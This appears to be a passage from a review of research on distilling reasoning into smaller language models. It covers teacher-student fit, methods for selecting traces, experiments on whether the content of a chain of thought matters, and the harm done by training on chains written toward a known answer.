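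Long traces also cause problems unrelated to missing knowledge. After training on them, the small student averaged 3,385 tokens per answer, compared with 576 after training on short solutions, and in one published example it repeated itself without stopping. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports that repetition accounted for over 60% of the wrong answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on long traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

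As a remedy, Li, Yue and colleagues mixed one part long traces with four parts short solutions. Trained on this mixture, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9%, better than with either kind alone, and its answers averaged 1,249 tokens. Mixing solutions from the large and small teachers in the same proportion gave 45.8%. Llama-3.2-3B also did best with the mixtures, by about 2 points. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) describes similar results for interpolated teachers, another way of combining long and short solutions. Their students typically do best at an intermediate setting.

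### Comparing students with their former selves

The table leaves out how well the students did before this training. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated the experiments with the published data and code and added that comparison. In most settings, distillation had made the student worse, so the original results mostly show which demonstrations harmed it least.

Kajitsuka and colleagues don't settle why the students got worse. The students had already learned a good deal of mathematics, and further training may have made them forget some of it or pushed them into an unfamiliar style. Students trained with fewer updates lost less.

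The benefit of mixing is also in doubt because the original code made only a tenth as many updates when training on mixed data as when training on a single kind. Kajitsuka and colleagues equalized the number of updates for a student with 7 billion parameters, and the large teacher's solutions alone then worked as well as the mixture or better. They made this correction only for the mixture of large and small teachers' solutions, so mixing long and short traces may still help.

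They also objected that Li, Yue and colleagues trained students only on problems that both teachers had solved. This filter was meant to ensure that any difference between students came from how the teachers wrote. But a stronger teacher is useful partly because it solves problems that a weaker one can't, and the filter discards those solutions.

Kajitsuka and colleagues then ran a more realistic test, using tasks that the students still had to learn. They chose 15 of the 23 varied reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, those on which the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 percentage points on average. They kept every correct solution from each teacher. The large teacher again had 72 billion parameters, but the small one now had 14 billion, and the students had between 0.5 and 7 billion. The researchers counted a result as a capacity gap if the weaker teacher produced better students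 at the smallest sizes but lost this advantage as student size increased.

| Teachers compared | Tasks where distillation consistently helped | Tasks with a capacity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Large and small | 11 | 8 |
| Long and short traces | 10 | 2 |

Eight out of eleven is a lot for a paper that plays down the capacity gap, but each task had only about 100 test questions, and the researchers ran most of the training only once. When they repeated four tasks with three random seeds, they found no capacity gap that was consistent across the seeds. With teachers from another model family, Gemma-2, they found a gap in one of five tasks.

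The researchers still recommend a clearly stronger teacher, mainly because of the two tasks on which the teachers' abilities differed most. In Dyck Languages, where a model has to supply the missing closing brackets in a sequence, the large teacher solved 90 of the 150 training problems and the small one solved 49. The large teacher's students scored 18.5 points higher on average and did at least as well at every student size. When the researchers kept only the 44 problems that both teachers had solved, the difference shrank to 3.25 points. In Word Sorting, it shrank from 5 points to 1.75. The stronger teacher's advantage thus came mostly from supplying more correct solutions.

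Averages over all 15 tasks suggest that fit matters too. Students trained on all of the large teacher's correct solutions scored 67.95%, and those trained on all of the small teacher's scored 67.49%. When trained only on the shared problems, the small teacher's students scored higher, 65.70% to 64.34%. The small teacher may therefore have written slightly better demonstrations of each problem, though a difference of about a point could be chance. A developer who chose the small teacher for that reason would have 159 fewer demonstrations out of 1,928.

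The recommendation applies only if the developer first checks that distillation improves the student at all. Developers may also be able to keep the strong teacher and change how it writes, since *TeacherGRPO* (2026) describes training a teacher to suit its student's capacity.

### Letting the student finish the solution

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a direct test of whether a particular solution suits a particular student, which comparing whole teachers can't show. In this test, called prefix recovery, the student gets the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and writes the rest, making four attempts from each point. The score is the share of the 12 attempts that reach the right answer.

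Suppose a student is tested on the full solution to the last-digit problem, with four attempts from each starting point. It finishes correctly once when given the first quarter of the solution, three times when given half and four times when given three-quarters, so its score is 8/12, or 67%. The jump between a quarter and a half suggests that the student couldn't complete the list 7, 9, 3, 1 alone but could use it when it was provided. Prefix recovery can find the gaps that matter to one student, which the completeness test in *Mind the Gap* can't do.

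Li, Guo and colleagues tested three Qwen3 students on the same 1,000 solutions. Half were "fragile", meaning the smallest student had a low success rate on them beforehand, and half were "robust". The solutions in the two halves were similar in length.

| Student | Recovery, all solutions | Robust | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 71.0% | 94.0% | 48.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 85.5% | 98.4% | 72.5% |
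| 4 billion | 91.9% | 99.1% | 84.8% |

The largest student had little trouble continuing many of the solutions that the smallest student couldn't continue. For the smallest student, the difference between robust and fragile solutions was 66 points after a quarter of the text and 23 points after three-quarters, so it often had trouble with the earlier steps.

The scores also helped predict when it would be worthwhile to have the student match the teacher's full next-token probabilities. This kind of distillation raised accuracy on olympiad problems by 4.3 points for the smallest student and 2.6 for the next smallest, but did not improve it for the 4-billion-parameter student. In a separate experiment, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by 15.8 points on fragile solutions and by 8.8 on the others.

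Li, Guo and colleagues did not use prefix recovery to choose training solutions, so their work does not show whether students learn more from solutions with high scores. They also trained with a single random seed. The score partly measures how hard the problem is, since solution length and the student's earlier success rate together explained 60% of the variation. A student that can solve a problem unaided will do well whichever correct solution it starts from. The test has no condition in which the student starts from nothing, which would help separate the problem's difficulty from how well the solution fits the student.

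### Choosing the most probable solution

A developer can also measure fit without having the student generate any text, by calculating the probability the student assigns to each token of a solution. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, collected answers to each question from several models and trained the student on the answer to which it assigned the highest probability. They reasoned that training on familiar text would disturb less of what the student had learned in pretraining.

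In the last-digit example, which uses invented probabilities, the student's average loss per number is 1.00 on the one-line solution and 0.04 on the full one, so this method would select the full solution. A student that already knew the cycle might assign both solutions equal probability.

Llama 3.1 8B averaged 41.5% on coding and maths tests after training on the answers chosen this way. It averaged 38.8% after training on answers from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest of the models that wrote answers, and 31.7% after training on three times as many answers picked at random. Evidently, a weaker model's answer was often a better demonstration than the strongest model's.

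The method is less reliable for long reasoning traces. Just, Ko and Jia (2025), in *The Signal is in the Steps*, found that it still worked when all the traces came from one teacher. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 35.3% before training. Training it on the one-third of QwQ-32B's traces to which it assigned the highest probability raised its score to 38.2%, while training it on the least probable third lowered it to 32.0%. But when they compared three teachers, Qwen3-32B's traces had the highest probability under the student and gave the worst results.

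Just and colleagues blame repetition. In one trace, the teacher stated the answer 177 times. The model gave the final 7 a probability of 16% the first time, 90% when the teacher checked the calculation and 99.99% at the end. By then it could copy the number from earlier in the text, so the later probabilities don't measure whether it could follow the calculation. A long, repetitive trace contains many tokens that are this easy to predict, which raises its average probability.

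Their solution is to score each step while showing the student only the question and a few preceding steps, then average the scores. They used this average to pick one trace for each of 817 problems, choosing only among correct traces from the three teachers.

| How the researchers chose the trace | 7-billion-parameter student | 32-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 40.7% | 65.1% |
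| Most probable as a whole | 41.2% | 63.2% |
| Most probable step by step | 44.0% | 72.6% |

Hiding most of the earlier text, like comparing only neighbouring steps, can make a good step look like a leap if it depends on a much earlier line. Just and colleagues also warn that a later step can score well because it follows correctly from an early mistake.

### When a familiar solution has nothing to teach

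A more basic objection to choosing the most probable text is that training changes a student very little if it already predicts every token. The best-fitting demonstration may therefore be one the student doesn't need. Zhang and colleagues accept this in the extreme case and advise against training a student only on its own answers, because that could reinforce its biases and stop it from learning anything new.

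A student model's own text can be useful training data. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that models learned more from their own traces than from those of the stronger DeepSeek-R1, whose traces differed from theirs in abstraction, notation and level of detail. Training a model on a selection of its own traces can make it produce its better ones more often, even if it learns no new method.

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, looked for a measure that would favour text that is new to the student but within its reach. They compare this balance to the zone of proximal development, psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. They trained five students on traces from each of 11 teachers, using the same 5,000 maths problems. The table shows the average accuracy (%) for five of the teachers.

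| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 33.0 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 35.2 | 40.2 | 18.2 |

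DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, was within half a point of the best teacher for two students and about 5 or 6 points behind for the other three. That supports the view that a demonstration must fit the learner. But QwQ-32B was within 1.2 points of the best teacher for every student, and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus was the worst for all of them. Much of a teacher's effectiveness therefore did not depend on the student.

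The measure that Yang and colleagues propose uses each token's rank as well as its probability. The student's most probable next token has rank 1, the second most probable has rank 2, and so on. They add up the ranks of all the tokens in a trace and divide by the sum of their −log p values, which they call surprisal:

rank–surprisal ratio = Σ rank / Σ (−log p)

A low ratio is better. The figures below are invented to show how it treats three kinds of token.

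| Token | Probability | Rank | −log p | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 9.5 |
| Unexpected but plausible | 0.1 | 2 | 2.30 | 0.9 |
| Out of reach | 0.0001 | 100 | 9.21 | 10.9 |

A trace scores well if it often uses the student's second or third choice of word, and badly if it contains only words the student would have written anyway or would almost never write. Across the 11 teachers, the ratio had an average correlation of 0.86 with the students' results. The correlation was 0.49 for average surprisal, which is used to choose the most probable trace, and 0.51 for scoring with only nearby context, following Just and colleagues. Their improvement therefore seems to depend on which teachers are compared. GRACE, a score from *In Good GRACEs* (2025) based on how a teacher's solutions would change the student's parameters, had a correlation of 0.59.

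Yang and colleagues then selected one of 33 traces for each problem. Qwen3-14B scored 78.6% when they selected traces by the ratio, compared with 73.4% for the most probable traces and 70.2% for random ones. Qwen2.5-3B scored 34.8%, 28.9% and 27.9%, respectively. Both students scored slightly higher with the traces selected by the ratio than with those from any single teacher.

The ratio has weaknesses. Yang and colleagues count any rank above 100 as 100, because very unlikely words would otherwise dominate the total. Lowering the limit to 50 reduces the correlation from 0.86 to 0.70, and they have no theory that explains the measure or where the limit should be. They tested the ratio almost entirely on mathematics. A simple quality score based on the words in a trace, regardless of the student, had a correlation of 0.65, higher than every student-specific measure except theirs.

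All these methods choose among solutions that already exist. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* starts from the student's mistakes instead. The student attempts each problem five times. If it keeps giving the same wrong answer, the teacher writes corrections aimed at that misconception. If its wrong answers vary, the teacher writes out a complete method, and if it fails only occasionally, the teacher changes as little as possible. From up to five correct candidates, the researchers choose the one whose first eight sentences after the student's error are most probable to the student. Later sentences are a weaker measure of fit because the teacher has already fixed the error by then.

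Llama 3.1 8B averaged 79.0% on five maths tests with this method, 77.3% when the researchers scored the whole correction and 76.6% when they chose a correct candidate at random. The average fell further, to 72.9%, when the teacher was given the same instructions for every kind of mistake, so tailoring the instructions mattered more than how the researchers chose among the corrections. The method did less well on harder competition problems, scoring 44.3% against 48.8% for a rival that also trains on corrected mistakes. The researchers suggest that the teacher may have produced too few correct candidates to choose from on those problems.

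## The view that the content of the steps matters little

Some researchers doubt that a student model learns from the meaning of the steps in a demonstration, which the explanations so far all assume. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that models answer better when they write a chain of thought first, but argue that the text need not lead to the answer in any way a reader would recognise as logical.

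On this view, a chain of thought can be treated as a learned addition to the prompt. Some extra text makes a correct answer more probable, and training teaches the model to write such text. The text doesn't have to make sense to people. Gibberish added to a prompt, for instance, can get a model to ignore its safety training.

If this view is right, the comparison with a human novice may be misleading. A person who can't follow the one-line last-digit solution needs the information in the list 7, 9, 3, 1, but a model might benefit from the list only because it puts more text, in a regular form, between the question and the answer.

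### Search records from the wrong maze

Researchers rarely check whether a whole chain of thought is valid, because ordinary language is too ambiguous for a program to verify. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by using mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 demonstrations, each consisting of a maze, a record of the search (the trace), and the path found. The search used A*, a standard algorithm that always continues from the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. A* has strict rules, so a program could replay the trace a model produced and flag any illegal operation, such as entering a wall.

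One model, trained on mazes without loops, solved 79.9% of new mazes of the same kind, and 97.7% of its correct paths came with a valid trace. Another, trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, solved 56.2%, and 81.1% of its correct paths came with a valid trace. In a smaller experiment, the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 88% on mazes as hard as those in training to 52% on the hardest.

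These invalid traces are weak evidence that content doesn't matter, because a single error makes a trace of several thousand tokens invalid, and the rest may still have guided the model. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test, pairing each maze and its correct path with the search record from a different maze.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Trained on paths only | Correct traces | Traces from other mazes |
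|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | Same kind | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| No loops | No loops, long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| No loops | Cave-like | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Same kind | not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Cave-like | not reported | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did about as well as the models trained on correct traces, or much better. After reinforcement learning, the swapped-trace model trained on loop-free mazes solved 99.5% of them, compared with 89.6% for the correct-trace model. Models trained on a mixture of correct and swapped traces did worse than models trained on either kind alone. Valmeekam and colleagues take this as a sign that consistency matters more than correctness in traces.

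Part of the advantage may come from swapped traces being easier to write. Across all the tests, the random-walls model trained on correct traces wrote a malformed trace in 31% of its responses, compared with 4% for the model trained on swapped ones. A model that imitates a real search has to keep track of hundreds of cells and may never reach an answer if it loses its place, while a model that writes about some other maze has much less to track. This could explain why training on irrelevant traces works better than training on relevant ones, but not why it works better than training on the path alone. Extra tokens of any kind may help by giving the model more computation before it has to answer.

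Swapped traces did not help in a later arithmetic study, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), whose team included two of the maze researchers. They trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial word problems that took up to 15 operations to solve, then tested them on longer ones as well. In some versions of the training data, they jumbled the tokens in the opening sentences of each trace.

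| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences jumbled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% jumbled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

On the longer problems, the models trained on swapped traces were close to guessing, since always answering 0 would score about 15%. They also did no better than models trained without traces. But jumbling the first tenth of the sentences did no harm. The jumbled text was unreadable, but it still contained the right names and numbers for the problem. These models apparently needed relevant information, but not always in a form a person could follow.

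### Wrong digits and shuffled steps

Both sides of the argument cite an experiment with a much larger, pretrained student. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. The student's average accuracy on four maths tests rose from 54.2% to 66.3%. (The paper's table lists the starting average as 56.7%, but the four scores in it average 54.2%.) They then repeated the training with altered data, and one set of changes affected the content within steps.

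| Change to the content | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 20% of digits replaced at random | 64.5% |
| 50% of digits replaced | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced | 2.7% |
| All phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |

The other set left the steps themselves intact but changed which steps appeared, or their order.

| Share of steps affected | Deleted | Shuffled | Replaced with steps from other problems |
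|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 62.3% | 62.3% | 63.7% |
| Two-thirds | 53.5% | 57.2% | 52.0% |
| All | 49.5% | 56.1% | 44.5% |

Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. The results clearly show that a student can tolerate many wrong digits, and that extensive deletion or shuffling does more harm. The student also learned well from solutions that ended in wrong answers, as in the Nvidia experiment. Small differences between scores mean little, because two of the four tests have only 30 and 40 problems. For example, removing a fifth of the phrases such as "wait" gave a lower score than removing all of them.

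However, wrong digits leave much of the content in place. If the last-digit solution listed 7, 2, 3, 8 instead of 7, 9, 3, 1, it would still teach a student to list the last digits and look for a cycle. The correct digits are also easy to recover from the whole dataset. When 70% of digits are replaced at random, the right digit still appears 37% of the time (30% untouched and 7% by chance), while each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. A student that favours the most probable digit will usually pick the right one. When every digit is random, the right digit is no more common than any other, and accuracy collapses.

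Structure also depends on content, since one step follows from another only because of what both contain. Students trained on shuffled traces learned the style of the traces but got little of the benefit. They wrote long answers full of words such as "alternatively", and over 92% of their responses began with such a word, when there was nothing yet to reconsider. Inserting steps from other problems is similar to swapping traces between mazes, but it left the student almost 10 points below where it started. One difference is that each swapped maze trace was still a coherent search, whereas the traces with inserted steps jumped between unrelated problems.

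The deletions test the effect of omitted steps only indirectly, because another model had divided the traces at each change of direction or self-check in the reasoning, so one "step" could contain a whole line of argument. Deleting all of them left only the finished solution and its explanation. The student then did worse than before training, but this result fits the view that it needs every small inference no better than it fits the view that it needs to see the search.

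### Traces that people find hard to follow

If students learn from the meaning of a trace, we might expect traces that people find clear to teach well. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested this with questions about dates, such as where else a man worked while he was employed at a certain university, given a list of his jobs. They fine-tuned four student models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four kinds of trace: full traces from DeepSeek-R1, summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, and short traces generated by a rule. The rule-based traces stated how the two periods were related and quoted the relevant fact.

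The full traces produced the most accurate student in three of the four cases, with Qwen3-8B the exception. The rule-based traces produced the least accurate students. The researchers then asked 100 people, 25 for each kind of trace, to rate five examples on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Kind of trace | Could follow each step | No major gaps or missing steps | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DeepSeek-R1 traces | 3.46 | 3.33 | 4.65 |
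| Summaries | 4.54 | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanations | 4.28 | 4.26 | 2.92 |
| Rule-based traces | 4.84 | 4.72 | 2.31 |

The traces that people rated lowest were therefore the best training data for most of the students. Kambhampati and colleagues cite this as evidence that what helps a model is largely separate from what helps a person. It is good evidence against choosing training data by how readable it is.

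The study is weaker evidence that content doesn't matter, because the rule-based traces leave out a step. In a published example, a man worked at the university from 1965 to 1966 and at a museum from 1964 to 1975. The trace gives the relation as "during" and quotes the fact about the museum, but it never compares the dates. People can easily see that one period contains the other, which may be why the human raters noticed no gap. A small model may need the comparison in writing, and a long trace is more likely to include it. If so, the result is an example of the expert blind spot, with the raters as the experts. The questions were also easy for people. In a shorter account of the study, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati suggest repeating it with domain experts and with maths or coding problems.

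Bhambri and colleagues also compared correct rule-based traces with ones that named the wrong relation and the wrong fact. Both kinds were followed by the right answer. Incorrect traces did better in three of seven combinations of student and task. For Qwen3-1.7B on the questions about dates, accuracy was 63.9% with incorrect traces and 52.9% with correct ones. But training on answers alone gave 60.3%, and beat the correct traces in five of the seven combinations. Replacing correct traces with incorrect ones can't show much about why traces help elsewhere if the correct ones don't help in the setting being tested.

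### What a pretrained student already has

Results from small models trained from scratch on formal puzzles may not carry over to large pretrained ones. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated their maze experiment with a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B-base, and describe the results as largely consistent with the others, but the benefit of training on swapped, irrelevant traces mostly disappeared. The model's accuracy on loop-free mazes rose from 1.3% to 98.0% after training on swapped traces, but training on paths alone raised it to 99.7%, so the model may have needed little more than the answer format. On mazes with long corridors, it scored 99.3% with correct traces, 78.2% with paths alone and 76.6% with swapped traces. Across the five kinds of maze, swapped traces did worse than paths alone on four, and correct traces did best on four.

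Errors may also do little harm to a pretrained student because it already has the knowledge and only needs to learn the pattern of using it at length. Li, Cao and colleagues found signs of this. Their student learned about as much when training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, a method that tends to work poorly for teaching new knowledge. On olympiad problems, the fine-tuned student was about as accurate as the same model before fine-tuning would be if it had 2 to 16 attempts and only needed one to be correct. Llama 3.1 8B, which solved less than 10% of these problems in eight attempts, gained little from the same kind of training.

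On this reading, wrong digits do little harm to a student that can already calculate, but errors should matter more on tasks it can't yet do. Results from Chandra and colleagues fit this. On grade-school problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 59% after training on solutions with wrong answers and 58% after training on solutions with correct ones. On the number game Countdown, which it could hardly play before training, it scored 21% with wrong answers and 38% with correct ones. The comparison isn't exact, since the student was learning wrong answers as well as faulty steps.

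Solutions with wrong answers can also contain plenty of sound reasoning. When Chandra and colleagues read ten of them, six had only minor problems, while four of ten solutions with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. They also trained Gemma-2-2B on correct solutions mixed with the ones full of invented formulas. As the share of flawed solutions rose, the model's accuracy fell steadily from 23% to 8%, and it had reached 18% when they made up a quarter of the data. Scattered mistakes evidently harm a student model less than reasoning that is bad throughout.

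Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by comparing a method that a pretrained model already knows with one it doesn't, such as the rules of an invented arithmetic. For each method, they would train copies of the model on correct traces, traces swapped between problems, or answers alone, then test them on problems longer than those in training. If content matters little, swapped traces should work about as well as correct ones for both methods. If the model is drawing on knowledge it already has, swapped traces should fall further behind correct ones on the unfamiliar method than on the familiar one.

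Another copy could train on digits changed by a fixed rule, such as always adding 1, because random errors are too easy to average out. Testing the comparison with a human novice would take a narrower experiment, in which researchers delete either an inference the student can make for itself or one it can't, while keeping the trace the same length. If only deleting the inference it can't make hurt the student's performance, the student would be missing the content of the step, as a novice does.

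## Does a demonstrator who knows the answer teach bad habits?

Suppose one of four closed boxes holds a key. An expert knows which box and opens it straight away. A learner watches many rounds, with the key in a random box each time, and then has to find the key alone. If the learner copies the expert by opening a single box, it has to pick at random and succeeds 25% of the time. A learner that opened one box after another would always find the key, in 2.5 openings on average, since the key is equally likely to turn up on the first, second, third or fourth.

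The expert's demonstrations are correct, but they depend on information that the learner won't have. More demonstrations wouldn't help, because the best a learner can do under the fine-tuning loss is to give each box a probability of 0.25, which leaves a loss of 1.39 per demonstration.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves that when a teacher can see more than its student, a perfectly trained imitator averages the teacher's actions over all the situations that look the same to the imitator. One of the paper's examples has four doors. Opening the first earns 1 point but requires a code, which a learner could find by trial and error. One of the other three earns 2 points and the other two lose 2 points each, and the good door changes from round to round. The teacher knows which door is good and always opens it, so the imitator picks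 one of those three at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average. It never sees anyone enter the code, because the teacher has no reason to.

### Mistaking a choice for evidence

In the recordings of the four boxes, every box the expert opened contained the key. If the expert chooses box 3, a model trained to predict these recordings would be right to predict that the key is there. But if the model picks box 3 at random and treats the choice as the expert's, it will predict with certainty that the key is there, even though the chance is still only 25%. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this mistake a self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021).

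They also simulated repeated choices among five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An imperfect expert chose the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator that counted its own choices as evidence, as if the expert had made them, settled mostly on a wrong machine in two of three runs. Seeing the expert choose a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best, rather than any particular other machine, by 6, and seeing it fail to pay divides those odds by 3. So each time the imitator tried a machine and lost, its odds for that machine doubled. When it learned only from the payouts, it came to favour the best machine in all three runs.

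A language model can make the same mistake with its own words. If it guesses that the last digits repeat every 6, it may carry on as if the 6 came from someone who had worked out the cycle. Ortega and colleagues expect this effect to be small when the text makes clear what the writer knew. A maths question contains everything needed to answer it, at least in principle. But Leo Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, points out that the same problem arises when the demonstrator is better at working things out. A model that imitates someone good at mental arithmetic will use a calculator as rarely as that person does, even if it needs one more often.

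Ortega and colleagues argue that recordings alone can't generally solve the problem. The expert has to respond to what the learner does, as in DAgger. If the learner opened an empty box and asked for advice, the expert would point to a different one. Over many rounds, the learner would pick up the habit of trying boxes it hadn't opened yet, and would match the searcher's average of 2.5 openings.

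### Chains written towards a known answer

Developers sometimes deliberately give the demonstrator an answer the learner won't have. When a model can't solve a training problem, they may show it the correct answer and ask for a chain of thought that reaches it. The result, called an answer-conditioned chain, passes the usual filter because it ends in the right answer.

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests what a model learns from chains of thought written with the answer already given. Qwen3-8B wrote chains for the same 935 maths problems under two prompts. One gave only the problem, and the other also gave the answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers kept one correct chain per problem from each prompt and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set, using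 the same settings. Neither copy saw the answers when tested.

| Test | Answer hidden while writing | Answer shown, with a request to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| Minerva (graduate-level science and maths) | 48.7% | 38.5% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (harder competition problems) | 71.7% | 44.4% |

Each figure is the average of three training runs. Qwen3-8B had scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before this training, so the chains written without the answer left its score unchanged and those written with it made the score much worse. The loss mostly grew with difficulty, and the easiest of the five MATH-500 levels showed no loss. The AIME tests have only 60 problems in total, but the loss on them was at least 26 points in every run.

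The student trained on answer-conditioned chains gave no answer within the length limit on 7.4% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student. When both gave an answer, the answer-conditioned student was still 9.5 points less accurate. It also wrote longer chains than the other student, although it had trained on shorter ones.

Seeing the answer had shortened the training chains by about 5,800 characters on average. To check whether length caused the damage, the researchers cut each chain written without the answer to the length of its counterpart. A student trained on the cut chains scored 95.0%, so length wasn't the cause. This doesn't rule out omitted steps, because a cut chain keeps every step up to the cut, while a model that has seen the answer may skip steps throughout.

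### Early answers and the request to justify

Lee and colleagues noticed that in many answer-conditioned chains, the answer appeared near the start and an argument for it followed. They split the 935 chains into 438 where the answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning and 497 where it appeared later or not at all, and trained a student on each group. For comparison, they trained two more students on the same two sets of problems, using chains written without access to the answer.

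| Training chains | Problems in the early group | Problems in the late group |
|---|---|---|
| Answer shown | 64.2% | 86.2% |
| Answer hidden | 94.0% | 94.8% |

These MATH-500 scores come from one run. Over three runs, the early chains lowered scores by an average of 16.9 points more than the late ones did, after adjusting for differences between the problems.

Stating the answer early isn't harmful in itself. When the demonstrator wasn't given the answers to the early group's problems, 49% of the chains still stated the answer in the first fifth, and the student trained on them did well. The demonstrator had to find those answers before stating them. The researchers then deleted the line that first gave the answer from each of the 438 answer-conditioned chains, typically 1.4% of the text. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 88.8%, recovering most of the lost accuracy.

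In another comparison, the researchers always showed the answer but changed the instruction that came with it.

| Instruction | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Write reasoning that arrives at the answer | 78.9% |
| Derive the solution first and reveal the answer only at the end | 90.7% |
| Neutral instruction ("final-check") | 93.7% |
| Neutral instruction ("out-of-band") | 94.3% |
| No answer shown | 95.1% |

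Showing the answer cost about a point under the neutral instructions, while the request to justify it cost about 15 more.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found large losses in accuracy even with a neutral instruction. They showed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B a full solution, including the chain of thought, and told it to solve the problem correctly. Training the same model on 800 of the resulting chains lowered its accuracy from 92.2% to 65.5% on MATH-500 and from 54.8% to 20.2% on AIME 2024. When trained instead on 800 chains written without the solution, it scored 90.9% and 51.0%.

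The two studies' results may differ because they showed the model different amounts. A model given only the answer still has to derive it, but a model given a full solution can summarise it. The chains written with a full solution averaged about 2,000 tokens, compared with 12,000 for those written without one. Kim and colleagues didn't match the lengths, so some of the loss may come from training a model on chains a sixth as long as its usual ones.

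Kim and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the loss of expressed doubt. In a sample of 100 problems, words such as "wait" and "maybe" appeared 183 times per chain when the model didn't have the solution and 9 times when it did. When they penalised these words during reinforcement learning, accuracy also fell, though by less. In the Nvidia experiment, deleting similar phrases from finished traces did little harm, perhaps because the changes of direction in the reasoning remained.

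### Rescuing the problems a model can't solve

The best-known method that uses answer-conditioned chains is STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022. A model attempts a set of problems and keeps the chains that reach the right answer. For each problem it failed, it gets the answer as a hint and writes a rationalisation, a chain that justifies that answer. It then trains on both kinds of chain. Without the hints, the model would train only on problems it could already solve.

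The main experiment by Lee and colleagues leaves out this benefit because it used only problems the model could solve without help, so they also ran a version of STaR. Adding rationalisations of failed problems lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 from 95.2% to 91.2%, even though the added chains covered new problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score fell from 92.2% to 90.7%, still well above its 79.6% before any of this training. A weaker model that solves few problems alone might gain more from the rescued problems than it loses, but the results for these two models don't show whether it would.

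### Where the penalty was small or absent

The same training caused no clear loss on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and the science test GPQA-Diamond. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because choosing an option requires little derivation. But these students were trained on maths problems, so the result doesn't show that training on justifications of known answers to science questions would be harmless. In programming, where the model saw a reference solution, the loss was about 9 points.

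The penalty also varied between models, from 1.2 to 29.8 points across eight models that trained on their own chains. It correlated at 0.96 with how much more often a model stated the answer early when it could see it. The least affected model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, hardly changed where it stated the answer. However, both sets of chains made that model at least 12 points worse, so there may have been little room for a further drop. Answer-conditioned chains can also harm models that didn't write them. Qwen3-8B lost 10 to 15 points when it trained on such chains from two other model families.

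In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that has seen the solution. Kim and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy on unfamiliar maths problems, by about 40% on AIME 2024 for one model. In chemistry, the same method produced shorter and more accurate answers, but the questions were of the same six types in training and testing, so the students had less need to search.

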